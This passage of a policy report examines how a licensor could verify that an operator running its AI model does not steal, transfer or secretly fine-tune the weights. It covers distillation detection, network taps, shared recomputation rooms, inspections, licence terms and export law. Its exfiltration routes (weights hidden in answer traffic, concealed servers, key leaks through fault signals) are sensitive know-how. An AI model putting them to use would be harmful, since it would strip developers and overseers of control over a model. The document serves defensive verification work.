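Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for evidence in the student itself. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped to fund the research. They take answers from several possible teachers and measure how well the suspect model predicts each one, compared with an earlier version of the same model:

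score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(suspect)

Here ℓ is the average prediction error per token. If the suspect has become much better at predicting one teacher's answers, that teacher is the likely source.

The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students the team trained, and from ten candidates for all seven models that other developers distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In another test, 32 training examples were enough to leave a recognisable trace.

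Deciding whether distillation happened at all was harder. A threshold set on the team's own students was correct in 85.5 per cent of cases with those students but only 53.6 per cent of cases with the seven outside models. When the team set the threshold using other students of DeepSeek-R1, the test detected distillation in six of the seven and made no false accusation after R1 was removed from the candidates. In the team's own experiments, accuracy was 60.5 per cent when the teacher had played no part in setting the threshold. A licensor could prepare by distilling its own model into several small students and using them to set the threshold.

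The test needs the suspect model's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of that model, and a rival with a closed model can withhold both. The investigator also needs the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. With only R1's final answers, the method never identified the right teacher. A licensor has its own model's reasoning, but a court or foreign inspector would have to get it from the licensor. The experiments also assume one teacher and one final round of training, while a real developer may mix answers from several models.

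A watermark can strengthen the evidence if the student learns it. In *WoE Wrote It?*, researchers trained a student on 40,000 answers from each of two watermarked teachers, one student per teacher. Their test flagged 79 and 81 per cent of the students' texts, against about 1.4 per cent for students of unmarked teachers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) describes a method that chooses the teacher's words specifically to leave a detectable trace in a student, with less damage to the answers than earlier methods. The method runs while the server is generating text, so at a licensed site it would have to be part of the approved software image.

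### When the operator serves the model

Anthropic could investigate the campaigns because the requests came through accounts and systems it could monitor. At a licensed site, the operator sees the customers' accounts, addresses and payments, but the licensor may see none of them. If an outside customer is distilling the model, the licensor depends on the operator to notice and to give up the income from a heavy user.

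An operator can distil the model without false accounts by saving the answers it already sends to customers and training a student model on them elsewhere. Those answers are genuine, so recomputing them reveals nothing, and saving them uses no extra chip-hours. The requests don't look unusual because real customers made them. Anthropic says Moonshot used its own customers' questions in this way, sending about 300,000 of them to Claude in ten days.

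These amounts of text are small for a site of this size. The 40,000 answers in *WoE Wrote It?* total about 80 MB, which the example site generates in seven seconds. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 500 tokens each, the site could generate that much text in about seven hours. An egress limit cannot stop this, because the site has to send those answers out anyway.

The licensor can at least withhold the most useful training material, the model's reasoning, by keeping it inside the protected environment and releasing only final answers. This works only if the operator cannot break into that environment. A watermark in the weights would still mark the answers the operator saves. But *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) notes that such protections work only if the owner applies them while it still controls the model, so the licensor has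 to add the watermark before delivery.

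## Checking a whole site when the operator may cheat

The operator controls the building where nearly all of these checks take place. If it is dishonest, it can forge an attestation, leave jobs out of the log, or feed old readings to a sensor from a time when it was following the rules. The verifier therefore needs evidence it can trust even if the operator is cheating. The operator will also want assurance that the verifier's equipment is not copying customer data.

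Researchers have studied this problem mainly for treaties between rival states. One of the most detailed plans is Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from MIRI. He assumes that whoever runs the data centre also owns the models in it. A licensed operator does not own the model it runs, so parts of the plan have to change.

### A cheat who has to stay hidden

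Cankaya assumes that both sides will break the rules only if they expect to get away with it, because an open breach would end the agreement. Cheating then does not pay if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of detection, L is what the operator loses if caught, and G is what it gains by cheating. If a breach is worth $1 billion and getting caught costs $4 billion, any detection chance above 25 per cent is enough. In ordinary computer security, an attacker can try as often as he likes and has to succeed only once. An operator that must stay hidden has the opposite problem, because a single failure exposes it and the verifier can keep adding checks.

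This reasoning applies better to daily misuse than to theft. An operator that secretly runs a forbidden service has to escape detection every day, but one that wants the weights needs to succeed only once, and it keeps the copy even if caught. If a state wants the model more than it fears any penalty the licensor could arrange, no value of p will deter it. The site still needs barriers that do not rely on deterrence, such as the egress limit.

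### Taps on every cable

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, usually without interrupting it. The technology is well established. Cankaya cites the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 devices in Frankfurt to record trading traffic. He would enclose the AI chips in a guarded perimeter and tap every cable that carries data across it. The taps record a customer's request as follows:

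1. The prompt enters and the answer leaves over a tapped cable. The tap sees only a stream of bytes, mixed with technicians' logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap cuts the stream into slices, computes a hash of each slice, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. A splitter in the outgoing fibre gives the operator the same hashes. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
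4. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.

If each hash covers 1 MB, the example site's 1,000 GB of daily output produces a million hashes, or 32 MB. Storing the output itself for 90 days takes 90 TB, plus space for the prompts.

The operator cannot alter a record once the verifier has its hash. It also cannot leave a job out, because anything that crosses the cable produces a hash, whether or not the operator lists it in the manifest. This fills the main gap in recomputing logged answers, which cannot catch a job the operator never logged. The log is complete only for the tapped cables, so the site still needs the shielding, searches and guards that close the other ways out.

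The verifier supplies the tap, so the operator has reason to distrust it. Cankaya would build it from circuits that do one fixed job and run no software. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data, so each side records arrival times itself. The operator's device then converts the light signal to electricity and back, and sends it on in batches or at random moments. This removes anything hidden in the light or the timing. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator's device did not change the hashes.

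The design relies on splitters because both sides can inspect them. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, which can be examined with a microscope. Chips are much harder to check. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which even an electron microscope would hardly reveal. According to Cankaya, arms-control engineers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In his plan, each side needs to trust only its own processors.

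The perimeter might hold a few hundred chips, and the taps do not record what those chips send one another. An operator could run the 4-chip-hour fine-tuning job there unseen. Its 10 million tokens of training text take up about 40 MB and could arrive disguised as customers' prompts. The taps become useful when the altered model answers somebody outside, because the verifier may then pick that answer for checking. They do not help if somebody reads the answers on a screen inside the perimeter, so the guards also have to control who can read them there.

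### A room that neither side controls alone

The traffic stays in the building, and so does the equipment that examines it. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters of computers with different suppliers. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. A check then goes like this:

1. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice in over a link that carries data only one way.
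2. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the job.
3. Each cluster confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, then recomputes the job.
4. Each cluster tests whether the job broke a rule, for example by using an unapproved model.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the room, and a splitter shows it to both sides.

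The operator commits to all of its records before learning which ones the verifier wants. The verifier can also check old traffic with software that did not exist when the traffic was recorded, so an operator that cheats has to guess what future software will be able to detect.

If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the check. If recomputation gives a different answer, somebody has to investigate, because the cause may be a fault or a false record. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the room and somebody has to investigate that too. Cankaya leaves the form of these investigations to the parties. He warns that a cheater can pass off violations as malfunctions, and that a verifier who treats every malfunction as a violation will soon destroy the agreement.

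Each cluster needs fast AI chips, which its owner may not trust either. Cankaya proposes putting a simple, trusted processor in charge of them. This processor sends the chips a job's inputs, then itself compares their output with the operator's claimed answer. Because the chips never receive that answer, sabotaged chips cannot fake a match.

The checks are much stronger if an honest rerun matches the original exactly. The tests described earlier allowed for small rounding differences, in which a thief could hide some data. Cankaya argues that a verifier can reproduce the rounding if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how it spread the model over the chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. He has demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion weights, using an emulator he has not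 yet tuned for speed.

If exact matching worked for the example model, every illicit answer would fail its check. A run of 10,000 random checks with no failures would then show, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.03 per cent of the traffic was illicit. That share is 300 MB a day, enough to move the whole model off the site in nine years, or in seven months if it were compressed sixteenfold. Checking 1 per cent of the site's answers, about 5 million a day, would lower the limit to 0.6 MB a day, which is still enough to leak a 32-byte key.

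### Protecting the bank's data and the licensor's weights

Suppose the operator is a bank. Its customers' text never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, and the licensor receives only hashes and verdicts. The licensor's weights also stay in the building, so the licensor can check the bank's work without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

Under a treaty, as in Cankaya's plan, the operator owns the weights and supplies them for each check. Under a licence, the operator's cluster in the shared room would hold a readable copy of the licensor's model, on hardware that the operator chose. One solution is to give the weights only to the licensor's and the third party's clusters, while the operator's equipment checks the hashes and monitors what leaves the room. The operator could then no longer recompute the verdict itself, so it would depend on the third party if the licensor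 wrongly accused it.

The verdicts can leak information. A dishonest device in the room can cause a fault on purpose, and Cankaya counts each such event as one bit, so a 32-byte key would take 256 events. This may underestimate the leak. If an outsider can see which of 5 million daily checks failed, the choice of check carries about 22 bits, and a dozen faults would be enough to send the key. Releasing a single verdict for the whole day would prevent most of this leakage. Cankaya also wants both sides to agree on the number of faults above which they investigate.

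Two clusters could do the routine work, and the third party could bring in its own cluster only to settle disputes. This would be cheaper, but either side could block any verdict it disliked until the third party arrived. A permanent third cluster makes blocking less useful.

### What exists and what it might cost

Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines network taps with Token-DiFR, the seed-based comparison described earlier, on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Its account of the pilot gives no results. The firm is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and designing taps.

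Other parts are further from ready. The most advanced device Cankaya knows of for removing hidden signals from traffic is a reprogrammed network switch from Rice University, and nobody has yet built such a device in fixed circuits. Nobody has published a breakdown of the traffic entering and leaving an AI data centre. Cankaya's estimate of the cost of the taps assumes that total traffic is at most about 100 times the customers' traffic.

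His target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At the example site, two eight-chip servers for the shared room would add 1.6 per cent to the number of chips, and three would add 2.4 per cent. Taps, shielding and guards would cost extra. The percentage of added chips would be lower at a larger site, because the number of checks needed to rule out a given share of cheating does not grow with the size of the site. A site with 10,000 chips could use the same three servers.

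### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues do not rely on one system. They describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The clearest view of what the chips do | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved security problems |
| Network taps | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
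| Power meters and similar sensors, with recomputation | Some versions fit existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Fairly simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Fairly simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence work | May need no consent from the other side | Outsiders find the evidence hard to check |

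They believe each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed, but they expect operators to be able to evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress. They were considering much larger projects, and the layers are weaker against the smaller breaches that matter at a licensed site.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a breach that many people know about. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a breach has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others. A secret training programme with 100 staff then has an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year, while three people who carry one drive off the site have a 6 per cent chance. A reward for reporting could raise these figures, but a state that can threaten the families of its staff could lower them.

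### How long it would take to build

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a longer study published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

The study describes two routes. The first uses the protected modes that some AI chips already have, so it needs no new kind of chip. According to the study, though, today's versions would probably not withstand attacks by a capable state. The second puts new devices on the network, much like Cankaya's taps. Engineers might design, build and install these devices in as little as several months of focused work. Adding new security features to the AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then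 produce enough of them to matter. The study gives no price for the network route and describes its difficulty, cost and timing as open questions.

Both routes send the evidence to a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The operator's equipment produces commitments to its data, and the operator later sends the data in encrypted form. Computers at the neutral site confirm that the data matches the commitments, check it against the rules, and delete it.

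Harack and colleagues also propose a barrier that would encrypt outgoing data with two keys, one from each side, so that neither side could read a copied file without the other. At a licensed site, this could protect backups and fine-tuned versions of the model, but not its ordinary answers, because customers have to be able to read them.

Repairs would be a continuing expense because AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues suggest that an inspector may have to attend whenever technicians work on monitored hardware. If one chip in 20 needed attention each year, the example site would need about one visit a week. Delaying repairs until the next scheduled visit would save money on inspectors but leave chips idle.

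### Where the designs conflict

Harack and colleagues would examine the evidence at a neutral site, while Cankaya prefers a room in the operator's own building. For a licence, the choice depends on whether the weights or the bank's data need more protection. A neutral site keeps the operator away from the recomputing cluster, which holds a readable copy of the weights, but it requires the bank's data to leave the building. The licensor could send the weights to the neutral site directly rather than through the operator's network.

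Researchers also disagree about how far to rely on chip security. Cankaya advises the field to stop trying to make AI chips that two rivals can both trust. Harack and colleagues treat existing chip security as one of two workable routes, provided that guards and sensors protect the hardware, and Baker and colleagues count it as a full layer of verification. The cheap physical attacks described earlier support Cankaya's caution where the operator is a state. The chips' own protection is still worth having against a single disloyal technician, because it is already on sale.

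Baker and colleagues give people a larger role than Harack and colleagues do in the Oxford study. Half of Baker's verification layers depend on staff, informants or intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues consider such evidence too unreliable to support an agreement on its own, but they value it as a second source that states could set up quickly. At a licensed site, human evidence is most useful for what devices can't detect. For example, a technician can report a director's order to keep quiet, which a power meter can't detect.

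Researchers also disagree about how much detail the verifier needs. Baker and colleagues include compute accounting, which checks only the total amount of work. Cankaya thinks totals reveal too little and wants evidence that identifies every run of the model. The example site supports his view, since a small fine-tuning job there would be too small to notice in the total.

A sceptical essay in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence policy, argues that solving one verification problem for AI can worsen another. Each added check may expose valuable information, and attempts to limit that exposure leave doubts that opponents of an agreement can use to demand more checks. With Cankaya's taps, for example, the bank has to store every customer's conversation for as long as the verifier may ask for it, to prove that nothing is missing from the log, and that archive is a target for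 thieves. The parties could shorten the storage period, but then the verifier could not re-examine old traffic with better software.

### The example site, claim by claim

In the table below, "deployed" means somebody uses the check in a real service, though not necessarily at a licensed site. "Prototyped" means somebody has built or tested a version of it.

| Claim | Operator | Best available check | What it assumes | Status |
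|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy has left | Honest but careless | Encrypted weights, keys released only to approved machines, and an egress limit | Nobody breaks into the servers | Egress limits deployed at Anthropic; key release prototyped |
| No copy has left | Dishonest insider | The same, plus two-person access, searches at the door and recomputed answers | The insider has no partner among the guards or approvers | Two-person access deployed at Anthropic; recomputation prototyped |
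| No copy has left | Dishonest organisation or state | The verifier's own taps, guards and shielding, with recomputation in a shared room | Monitoring began before the weights arrived, and data has no other way out | Whole system proposed; pilot of taps and recomputation under way |
| No transfer to others | Honest but careless | Named accounts, and a log of key releases that the licensor holds | The operator's records are truthful | Named accounts deployed; key log prototyped |
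| No transfer to others | Dishonest insider | The same logs, stored off site, plus a fingerprint in this site's copy | The insider cannot edit the logs, and the licensor can query the suspect model | Fingerprints prototyped |
| No transfer to others | Dishonest organisation or state | Verifier's control of doors and logins, plus a fingerprint | The verifier can tell whom each user really works for | Control by a verifier proposed; fingerprints prototyped |
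| No dangerous fine-tuning | Honest but careless | Safety tests on every tuned model before use | The operator declares every job | Safety tests deployed by developers |
| No dangerous fine-tuning | Dishonest insider | A software image without training code, or full recomputation of each approved job | The insider cannot get round the protected environment | Image proposed; recomputation of training prototyped |
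| No dangerous fine-tuning | Dishonest organisation or state | Recomputed answers, memory checks and frequent reloading of the approved weights | Nobody uses an altered model inside the building | Whole system proposed; parts tested in laboratories |

A licensor could soon put in place most of the checks it needs for a careless operator. Nobody has deployed a complete set of checks for any of the three claims when the operator is a dishonest organisation, and each of those checks depends on the verifier controlling the building.

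The claim that no transfer occurred is the hardest to check by machine. A tap records a login, and a camera may show a face, but neither shows whether the person typing works for another company. An operator could also hire a rival's engineers for a month and truthfully list them as its own staff. The verifier would need employment records and interviews to detect this.

### A copy made before monitoring began

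Taps record only what passes after they are installed. If the operator ran the model for a week before then, or tampered with the servers on their way to the site, it may already have a copy of the weights. Later checks would find nothing wrong, because the operator would have no reason to steal them again.

The verifier should therefore inspect the building, seal the servers, test the taps and start the guards' shifts before the licensor sends the weights or their key. Cankaya leaves the secure installation of his system to later work, so the plan does not yet cover the stage at which a dishonest operator has the most freedom.

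At a site that is already running, the licensor can start again with the next model by installing the monitoring, delivering the new weights and stopping support for the old ones. This protects only the new model, because the operator can keep running any secret copy of the old one for as long as it has chips.

### A hidden computer inside the building

An operator could hide an extra server behind a false wall or inside a cooling unit and load a stolen copy of the weights onto it. Taps on the declared cables would miss it. One hidden server would be enough, since eight chips can hold the example model by the earlier estimate. It would add about 0.8 per cent to the power used by the 125 declared servers, and ordinary changes in demand could easily mask that increase on the building's main meter.

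Inspectors have better methods than reading the main meter. Harack and colleagues point to nuclear inspectors, who compare a building with its design and monitor the places where people and equipment enter. For data centres, Harack and colleagues would add cameras, heat sensors, microphones and radar inside the building. At the example site, inspectors could measure the rooms against the plans, trace every power cable and cooling pipe, and account for the electricity on each circuit separately. Harack and colleagues also warn that components keep getting smaller, so inspection methods that were thorough ten years ago may miss equipment today.

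The random memory requests described earlier may expose a hidden computer through their timing if it is connected to a declared server. A server reads its own memory in roughly 100 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another machine takes one or two millionths. Cankaya knows of no demonstration of using this difference to tell one server's memory from another's over a network. Timing would not expose a hidden computer that has no connection to the declared machines.

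### An undeclared site elsewhere

A stolen copy can also run in another building that the verifier may not know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups methods of detecting unauthorised data centres and training by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Some need little or none, some need its permission to enter, and others depend on rules about advanced chips.

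*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Six include satellites, five include aircraft, and five would monitor power consumption. Five would protect whistleblowers, and four would use human intelligence or interviews. Only two would monitor where AI researchers work, and only one would use geophysical sensors to look for underground construction. The paper notes that the list does not show whether these methods still work when the amount of computing that matters shrinks.

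Satellites work best on large sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found that the images contradicted some company announcements. Scher and Thiergart rate both ordinary and infrared imaging as feasible within a year. In infrared images, a working data centre may show nearly the same temperature all day, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. But ordinary images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and may not always distinguish a data centre from a factory.

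Records of electricity use can help, because a large data centre needs a lot of power. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing a state's declared sites with what is known about its power grid. A state may refuse to share details of the grid, since they would also help anyone planning to attack it.

States could try to avoid all of this by building in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide a cluster under the sea, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal it. The study focuses mainly on clusters large enough to train frontier models, but someone who has stolen a finished model needs far less equipment.

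The example model needs only one server, which would fit in an office. The server would not warm the roof enough for a satellite to detect, and its electricity use would not stand out from the neighbours'. A register of AI chips might show that eight were missing, but only if those eight had been registered. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could also fake a chip's reported location. For a site this small, the licensor would depend mainly on an informant, an intelligence agency, or a user of the stolen model who let the licensor test it for a fingerprint.

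## Licence terms, inspectors and law

The technical checks depend on a contract that lets the verifier enter buildings to tap cables and lets the licensor withdraw its keys. A licensor that withdraws its keys without a contractual right to do so may have to compensate the operator for lost business. Where an operator might ignore its contract, the checks also depend on the law.

### What the operator has to agree to

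| Term | What the operator promises | Checks that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared site | Floor plans, cable routes and the serial number of every chip and drive, with notice before any change | Key release to named chips, network taps, searches for hidden hardware |
| Declared staff | A list of everyone with physical or remote access, and of their employers | The ban on transfer to others |
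| Access for inspectors | Entry at any hour and short notice, with the right to open servers and interview staff | Seals, drive searches, memory checks |
| Retained logs | Key releases, prompts, answers, seeds, door records and declared training jobs | Recomputation, compute accounting |
| Notice of incidents | Immediate warning of a suspected theft or alteration of the weights | Closing the outgoing line in time |

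Along with the staff list, the licence has to define who counts as an outsider, so that an operator can't list a rival's engineers as its own. It could, for example, exclude anyone who has worked for a named competitor in the past year.

Inspections should come at random times, since an operator that knows the date can stop cheating for the day. If inspectors make n random visits a year and a breach lasts d days, the chance that at least one visit falls during the breach is

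1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ

With 12 visits a year, at least one is almost certain to fall during a theft that takes 200 days. If the thief compressed the model sixteenfold, the theft would take 12.5 days and the chance of a visit during it would drop to 34 per cent, and the inspector would still have to notice the breach. Raising the chance of a visit during the shorter theft to 90 per cent would take 66 visits a year, and a resident inspector might then be cheaper.

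The period for keeping logs should also take into account how long the slowest theft that worries the licensor would take. If a thief hides 5 GB of the model a day in the site's answers for 200 days, and the operator keeps answers for 90 days, the stored answers will contain only 450 GB of the 1,000 GB stolen. The licensor could use them to prove a breach but not to determine how much of the model was stolen.

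The licence needs its own deadline for reporting a theft of weights, probably an hour or less from when the operator's staff first suspect one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers 72 hours to report a theft, starting when they have good reason to believe that it happened. At a licensed site, the operator will often know first, and if it doesn't tell the developer, the 72 hours never begin. Seventy-two hours is also long enough for three copies of the model to leave the example site in its ordinary traffic.

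### From a lower cap to damages

An alarm may be false, so the licensor's first response should be easy to reverse. The licensor could lower the egress limit and refuse keys to servers that restart. If the operator cannot explain the alarm within a few hours, the licensor could stop renewing permission for the servers already running, which would shut the model down within a day at a site with 24-hour renewal. Ending the licence, supervising the destruction of the drives and claiming damages should wait for an investigation.

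By the earlier test of whether cheating pays, if the verifier had a one in ten chance of catching a breach worth $1 billion to the operator, damages would have to exceed $10 billion. Few operators could pay that, and a court might not order it. American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum far above a reasonable estimate of the loss, and English courts refuse to enforce one out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The licensor could argue that its loss is that large, but it could not multiply its loss by ten to make up for the low chance of detection. A state that operates the site may also claim immunity from foreign courts unless it has waived it in the licence.

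Refusing to supply the next model is a more practical sanction because it doesn't require going to court. A bank that has built its services around the model would lose a great deal, but a state that took the licence to steal the weights may have planned to leave anyway.

### Auditing a site against SL3

An inspector with the right to enter also needs a list of things to check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) provides one for sites that need protection against organised criminals and insiders. Its 262 controls, adapted from a general catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), address 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that an organisation could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

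NIST's companion guide for assessors describes three ways to check a control: examine, interview and test. For example, a separate RAND guide includes a control that restricts access to the weights by job role. To check it, an auditor would read the site's access policy, ask an engineer how he would open the weights, and then try to open them from an account that should not have that right. The test is the most informative step, since a written policy may describe a restriction that nobody switched on.

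The 262 controls average about eight per attack route, though a single control may protect several routes. An operator that passes 260 could still be exposed if the two it fails protect the same route. The licence should therefore require results for each attack route as well as a total.

RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and identified four elements that compliance depends on, including leadership. A licence could borrow audit rules from the FRONTIER Act. Under those rules, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to records, staff and systems, but the company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the premises and take no copies.

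An SL3 audit gives a licensor good reason to trust a careful operator and some protection against a disloyal employee. It does not cover theft by a leading intelligence service, which is the subject of the SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. It also does not cover theft by the operator's own management, who could pass the audit and switch off the controls the following week.

### Vetting staff and protecting those who report

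The personnel controls in NIST's catalogue include screening people before they get access, rescreening them later, removing their access when they leave, and applying the same rules to contractors. At a site like an AWS AI Factory, both the host's technicians and the customer's guards would need vetting.

The licensor has to decide whose vetting it will accept. A government security clearance is useful evidence that a technician is unlikely to sell the weights to criminals. But it also means the government trusts the technician, who may be more likely to obey if that government orders a theft. The licensor could ask to veto names on the staff list or to post its own guard at the door, although employment and privacy laws may limit what it can ask about individuals.

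If vetting fails to prevent a breach, whistleblowers can report it, but the law gives them little support at a licensed site. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but not a technician employed by a bank that licenses the model. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but officials would have to review only the reports that developers send. The bill would not stop employers from dismissing people who report.

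A licence can fill part of this gap by giving every listed employee a direct line to the verifier, forbidding confidentiality agreements that cover breaches, and promising a reward for reporting them. It should also let employees enforce these terms, because they are not parties to the contract. None of this would reassure an employee whose own government is behind the theft.

### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

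The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear plants for more than 60 years. A state declares its plants and the nuclear material in them, and inspectors check the declaration. They put seals on containers and install cameras in storage halls, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. They also calculate how much material is unaccounted for:

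material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material early enough for other states to respond. It estimates how much material a first bomb would require, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and how long a state would need to turn it into weapon parts. This would take seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for spent fuel. The IAEA then aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium within about a month and of spent fuel within about three months.

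A licensor can plan in the same way, by estimating how fast someone could cheat and scheduling inspections to match. The main difference is that stolen weights need almost no preparation. A thief with a suitable server and a readable copy can start using the model within minutes, so the verifier has to raise the alarm before the last part of the file leaves. The verifier should therefore fix the egress limit first, because that limit determines how often it has to check.

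The seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections need few changes, since a server cabinet can take the same kind of seal as a fuel container. Inventory accounting can't detect copied weights, because the original stays in place, but it does work for hardware. If the example site starts the year with 1,000 chips, receives 20 and destroys 15, inspectors should find 1,005. If they find 997, eight chips are missing, which is enough to run the model somewhere else.

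Nuclear inspectors also face the measurement error that limits compute accounting. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent has an uncertainty of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore rely more on cameras, seals and a constant presence. A verifier that can account for chip-hours only to within a few per cent would have to do the same.

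Two other nuclear tools lose most of their value when applied to AI models. Inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work stopped, but a deleted copy of a model leaves no physical residue. The IAEA's strengthened agreements, known as Additional Protocols, let inspectors into a declared site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. Even two hours would give an operator time to finish a half-hour fine-tuning job and erase the result.

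### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Governments can forbid the transfer of a model whatever the private licence says. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports the firm cites, another company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the models' hacking abilities.

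Anthropic switched the models off for everybody because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls about three weeks after the first letter. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic made commitments in return, including proactive work on security. A licence was "no longer required" even for in-country transfers, according to the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

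Before the directive, Mayer Brown writes, Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The directive also departed from Commerce's advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Withdrawing the directive did not settle whether Commerce could issue another.

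Using a licensed site abroad looks much more like an ordinary export than remote access does, because the weights are sent to a foreign data centre. Under existing American rules, sending technology with end-to-end encryption usually doesn't count as an export, with exceptions for storage in countries such as Russia and China. However, knowingly giving someone the means to decrypt it can require a licence. If the Commerce Department controlled weights again, releasing the key might be the regulated act, and the key broker's log would then be the evidence of it.

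The June letter was addressed only to Anthropic, but a general rule on model weights could directly bind an operator that passed the weights to a company in a third country or let a foreign technician read them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A licensed operator could start by recording the nationality of everyone on its staff list.

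### Laws aimed at developers

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. The order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The disclaimer does not prevent a developer from licensing its model privately on strict terms, but it does mean that an operator cannot point to a federal permit as proof that its site is secure.

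Some states have gone further. Illinois imposes duties to secure model weights and requires audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors as saying that federal rules would replace the frontier laws in Illinois, California and New York. The bill would override only state duties on developers, so states could still regulate companies that merely deploy a model. This suggests that the Illinois duties also fall mainly on developers.

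The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026) would apply to anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers above certain levels of revenue and spending would have to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and alteration, and hire an outside auditor every year. The largest would also have to hire a government-licensed verification body that reports at least every six months. Fines for breaking these duties could reach $1 million a day.

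An operator that only runs the model would have none of these duties, but one that fine-tunes it might. Under the bill, the original training run and later fine-tuning both count toward the threshold for a frontier model. A 4-chip-hour job on a model already over the threshold would produce another frontier model, and a court would have to decide whether the operator had "trained" it. The developer might also have to publish a new risk report before offering fine-tuning at the site, because the bill gives that as an example of a substantial change.

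The bill's broader emergency powers would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, along with fine-tuned and compressed versions of it. The suspension order would bind the developer and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. An operator that kept serving the model with the developer's help could be fined up to $10 million a day. The clause may not cover the operator a licensor fears most, one that has stolen the weights and runs them against the developer's wishes, because such an operator is not obviously acting in concert with the developer.

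The bill has not passed. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that its sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November, but that control of the House moves to the Democrats in January. A bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of a Congress, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

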